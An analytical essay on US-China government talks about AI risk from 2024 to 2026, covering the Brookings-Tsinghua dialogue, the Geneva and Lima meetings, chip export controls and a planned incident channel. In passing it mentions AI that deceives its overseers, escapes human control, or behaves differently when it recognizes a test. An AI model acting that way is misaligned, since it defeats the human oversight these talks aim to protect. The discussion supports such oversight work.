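In early 2024 there were decent reasons to start with topics other than AI that might surpass humans. Webster and Hass wanted topics on which officials could make progress quickly, and the two countries' experts didn't agree on how seriously to take such AI. Hass said at the 2025 webinar that his Chinese colleagues seemed more skeptical about when or whether it would arrive. Lu doubted that current methods would lead to it, though Xiao said that experts in China were fiercely divided.

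Later work also supports a narrow agenda. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren draw on past US-China mechanisms to argue that talks on shared risks can last when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in them. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, likewise recommend a modest exchange on technical risks, including AI reliability failures, without formal negotiations.

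But a narrow agenda could still have included loss of control. The Tsinghua team's 2024 account listed AI that exceeds "human cognitive limits" as a security risk. Lu said AI safety was a good place to look for common ground because it was technical and "none of us want the AI out of control". In February 2025 the two teams exchanged definitions of nine terms related to AI risk, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American glossary now defines loss of control as a situation in which humans can't direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or improves itself. So the participants in Hass's own dialogue had found a limited, practical way to discuss loss of control.

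It is much harder to agree to slow down AI development. Conner and his co-authors acknowledge critics who say that nobody could monitor or enforce such an agreement. The nuclear pledge has the same weakness, but neither side would gain much by breaking it. A country that secretly kept developing AI at full speed could gain a large commercial and military lead. By Webster and Hass's standard, a slowdown would have been a poor first topic. It would have been much easier to compare methods for testing advanced models, or to agree whom to call when one escapes human control.

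The two governments have since moved toward those smaller steps. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had agreed to this alert system in September, but said then that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

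## What obstacles did Hass see, and how did the talks turn out?

In their January 2024 Brookings roadmap, Webster and Hass warned that if the two governments failed to agree on common aims, the AI talks risked becoming another forum for the "ritual airing of grievances".

### The obstacles they named in advance

Some of the obstacles came from the subject itself. "AI" covered too many technologies, and the two countries had not agreed, internally or with each other, on which problem the talks were meant to solve. Diplomats can reduce these obstacles a lot by meeting beforehand, choosing a few topics and writing down what they mean by them.

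Other obstacles came from real conflicts of interest. The Chinese government resented the export controls, and its officials would be tempted to bring them up. Webster and Hass called any attempt to settle the issue in the AI talks a "nonstarter", because the Biden administration saw the controls as a matter of national security. American officials would be tempted to condemn China's use of machine learning to watch its own people. Webster and Hass thought this criticism might well be justified but would push the talks into a "cul-de-sac". Preparation can't remove either grievance, though the two sides can at best agree to raise them elsewhere.

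Webster and Hass also warned that the chance for progress might soon pass. They didn't say why, but distrust between the two countries was growing and the US presidential election was ten months away.

### Geneva

Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation to the Geneva meeting of 14 May 2024. Matt Sheehan had wondered whether China's internet regulator or its science ministry would be in charge of the Chinese side. Both sent officials, but the leader was Yang Tao, a diplomat who specialized in relations with the United States and ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania.

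Each side's choice of leaders fits its account of the Woodside agreement. The White House had described talks about the risks of advanced AI, and it sent technology officials. The Chinese government had described one more area of bilateral dialogue, and it put the diplomat responsible for the bilateral relationship in charge. These choices are consistent with the two sides having different purposes for the talks, but don't prove it.

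Afterward, each government issued a statement calling the discussion constructive. The White House said the two sides had compared their approaches to AI safety, and that the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The White House didn't specify which misuse, so it's unclear whether surveillance came up. China's foreign ministry said its officials had protested against American AI restrictions on China. It also wanted the United Nations to play the main role in governing AI.

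Each side complained about the other's conduct, much as Webster and Hass had feared. American officials had told reporters before the meeting that their technology controls weren't up for negotiation, in line with the roadmap's advice. The Chinese delegation still objected to the controls.

Xi had complained about export controls at Woodside in the same conversation that produced the AI talks, so a protest doesn't have to ruin a meeting. The bigger problem with Geneva was the lack of other results. The two governments issued no joint statement, announced no working group, and never held a second round while Biden was president.

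### Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. This time both governments published the point in nearly the same words.

The Lima statement matched the early win that Webster and Hass had proposed ten months before. But the United States, Britain and France had publicly made the same commitment in 2022, and a State Department official had urged China and Russia to match it in May 2024, so American negotiators could have had the idea without a think tank's help.

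The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue may have helped more on the Chinese side, by giving officials in Beijing some idea beforehand of what Americans meant by the pledge and why it might be safe to accept. That would be hard to show without testimony from Chinese officials. In the July 2026 Brookings podcast, neither Hass nor R. David Edelman, who has also taken part in the dialogue, claims credit for the statement.

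Timing probably mattered too. Biden had two months left in office and wanted a result from the AI talks. Four months before the pledge, China had suspended nuclear arms talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing evidently found it easier to accept a general statement agreed between presidents than regular meetings of officials about its arsenal.

### "Shambolic"

Hass assessed the Biden administration's effort in that podcast, recorded in Geneva two years after the official meeting there. Edelman asked him what two leaders are directing their officials to do when they announce talks on AI. Hass said the question was where progress was practical, and that the last administration's experience offered a lesson. It had tried an AI dialogue with China once, he said, and "it was shambolic." He said the meeting lacked diplomatic preparation, so the two sides arrived with different expectations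 about the agenda and what they would achieve.

As a remedy, Hass proposed that both governments do the groundwork and align their agendas and expectations "before they enter the room". This is ordinary diplomatic practice, and Hass had done similar work for Xi's 2015 state visit.

Hass wasn't an official in 2024, and he didn't say how he knew what had happened in the meeting, but the public record broadly supports him. The two governments described the talks differently in their Woodside readouts, and the statements after Geneva suggest that they hadn't resolved the difference in the six months between the meetings.

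The verdict leaves out Lima. If the Biden administration's AI diplomacy includes the presidents' own negotiations, it ended with a modest success on the item Webster and Hass had recommended. "Shambolic" may be a fair word for the Geneva meeting, but it is too harsh for the whole effort.

It also fits awkwardly with Hass's remark a minute later that seven years of unofficial talks had taught him progress is "very jagged". Some meetings seem to achieve nothing, and then the dialogue suddenly becomes more productive. He suggested judging the official talks with this in mind. By that standard, one poor meeting in Geneva was no disaster, and the governments' failure to meet again was more serious. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had held nine rounds by the time of the Geneva meeting. If its teams had stopped after an unproductive first round, they would not have produced a glossary or reached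 a shared understanding about nuclear weapons.

### Preparation or chips?

Hass's explanation is hopeful because governments can fix poor preparation. A less hopeful explanation is that the dispute over chips would have blocked even well-prepared talks. On this view, Chinese officials had little reason to help the United States make AI safer while Washington was trying to keep China from building the best AI, so they would have attended only to protest.

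The roadmap contained both explanations, since it warned about unclear aims and export controls. By 2026, Hass was talking only about the unclear aims.

Chinese leaders have been willing to talk about AI, and sometimes to agree on something, without getting relief on chips, which contradicts the strict version of the chip explanation. The United States tightened its chip controls a few weeks before Woodside, and Xi still agreed to hold talks on AI. The controls were in force when he accepted the Lima statement. In 2026, AsiaOne reports, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power, three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen. Xi still called for closer coordination on AI risks.

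But everything the two countries have agreed to so far has required little sacrifice from either. The dispute would probably matter more if the talks reached questions such as how each country tests its most advanced models. A Chinese official who described those tests in detail might reveal how capable the models were and how much computing power the developers had. American officials could use that information to judge how well the controls were working and where to tighten them, so China would have good reason to say little, even with a well-drafted agenda.

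I think Hass is right about why the Geneva meeting went badly, but the chip dispute may better explain why the Biden administration would have struggled to get much further. A second, well-prepared round would have tested this.

In October 2023, Hass cited tighter controls as evidence that the Biden administration was not going soft on China. In a 2025 essay against seeing AI as a race, he argued that the controls had spurred China to become more self-reliant. These views are compatible, since a policy can show resolve and still backfire, but the later essay makes the controls look much less worthwhile.

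Some evidence supports the self-reliance argument. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they could buy under license, because China was trying to build its own. According to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the top Chinese models were about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from about 15 percent earlier in the year. But Bessent also thought China's chips were probably many years behind. And the Chinese government had published a national AI development plan in 2017, five years before the broad controls, so the controls may have sped up a policy China would have followed anyway.

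The roadmap proposed keeping chip controls out of the AI talks because Webster and Hass thought the Biden administration wouldn't bargain over them there, so raising them would waste the meeting. They could still think the controls unwise and support discussing them in other channels, which the two governments had already opened by October 2023. But the roadmap didn't explain what China would get for leaving out its main grievance. A shared interest in safety might be enough for a pledge about nuclear weapons, but more demanding cooperation might need some progress on chips in other channels. If China does become self-sufficient in chips, the United States will have less to offer, because Chinese companies won't much want the chips it could release.

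### The talks resume under Trump

Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The US Treasury prepared for the trip, and its officials said beforehand that the leaders would discuss security and threats from nonstate actors such as terrorists and criminals, according to the introduction to Hass and Chan. This subject was narrower than the one the Biden administration had started with, and the two countries have fewer reasons to suspect each other over it.

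Hass thought the timing was encouraging. Trump and Xi knew they would meet again in Washington in September, so by announcing talks in May they had set themselves a deadline to show some progress.

The preparation looked better this time. On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes Bessent as wanting "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". The US kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. At that point Beijing hadn't said whether it would accept.

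By the end of the week, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) had announced that the two countries would set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match almost word for word. This was an improvement, because the two governments had described the AI item quite differently after Woodside. At least part of the groundwork that Hass wanted had been done.

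Even so, the texts differ on what to call the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use his term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text says "AI" throughout. The difference may be harmless, since both governments seem to mean the same technology. But to most specialists, superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans, so officials who want to discuss current systems may need to clarify what they mean.

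The two texts also differ slightly on the date of the next exchange, which is "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. "Next" presumably refers to the September talks. China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI at those talks, as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry evidently meant the first under that trade mechanism, since officials had met in Geneva two years earlier.

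Putting AI in the trade channel helps because the officials who discuss chips and tariffs are nearby, so a Chinese negotiator can complain about export controls in a separate meeting. But trade officials may know little about testing models, and either government could start treating safety talks as something to trade for tariff cuts.

It was still unclear who would run the new dialogue for China. On 8 October a reporter asked the foreign ministry when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking "the competent department" but did not name it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* Sheehan had warned about this sort of uncertainty three years earlier.

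Experts had modest hopes for November. At a Brookings event on 6 October, China Daily reports, they hoped the governments would turn the talks into a regular dialogue and find a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. Sheehan also suggested technical exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they recognize a test, and how to build secure environments that can contain them. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, didn't think arms control was a suitable model, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need.

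According to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio said a month later, on 10 November, that there had been conversations "at a technical level" but nothing to announce. He said each side had heard the other's perspective and that the talks were "still a work in progress". Bessent sounded more definite the same day. The Straits Times reported that he expected the dialogue to cover the testing of advanced models and ways to keep humans in command of them, and that he said it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

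But those were American expectations. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that China's public summary didn't list these topics and that the governments hadn't announced a date. Nor had they said who would staff the incident channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side might mistake a technical failure for an attack, which is close to the danger Hass and Kahl had described in April 2024. Officials can use a hotline to ask what happened, but it works much better if they have already agreed which incidents warrant a call.

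Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the Chinese account, doesn't mention the understanding on military AI that Bessent announced afterward. It reports Xi's view that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control". Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The same day, he rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two governments' accounts of the summit differed on AI, as they had after Woodside.

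Trade talks were moving faster. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi had also agreed on in May, held its first meeting by video on 13 November. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and export controls, and that starting with something easy could build trust.

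On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next AI round as set for that month. No report has come to light that the round took place, nor any announcement that the governments postponed it. Whether the talks happened on time may depend on which text one reads, because the technical conversations Rubio described might count as an exchange "by November". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
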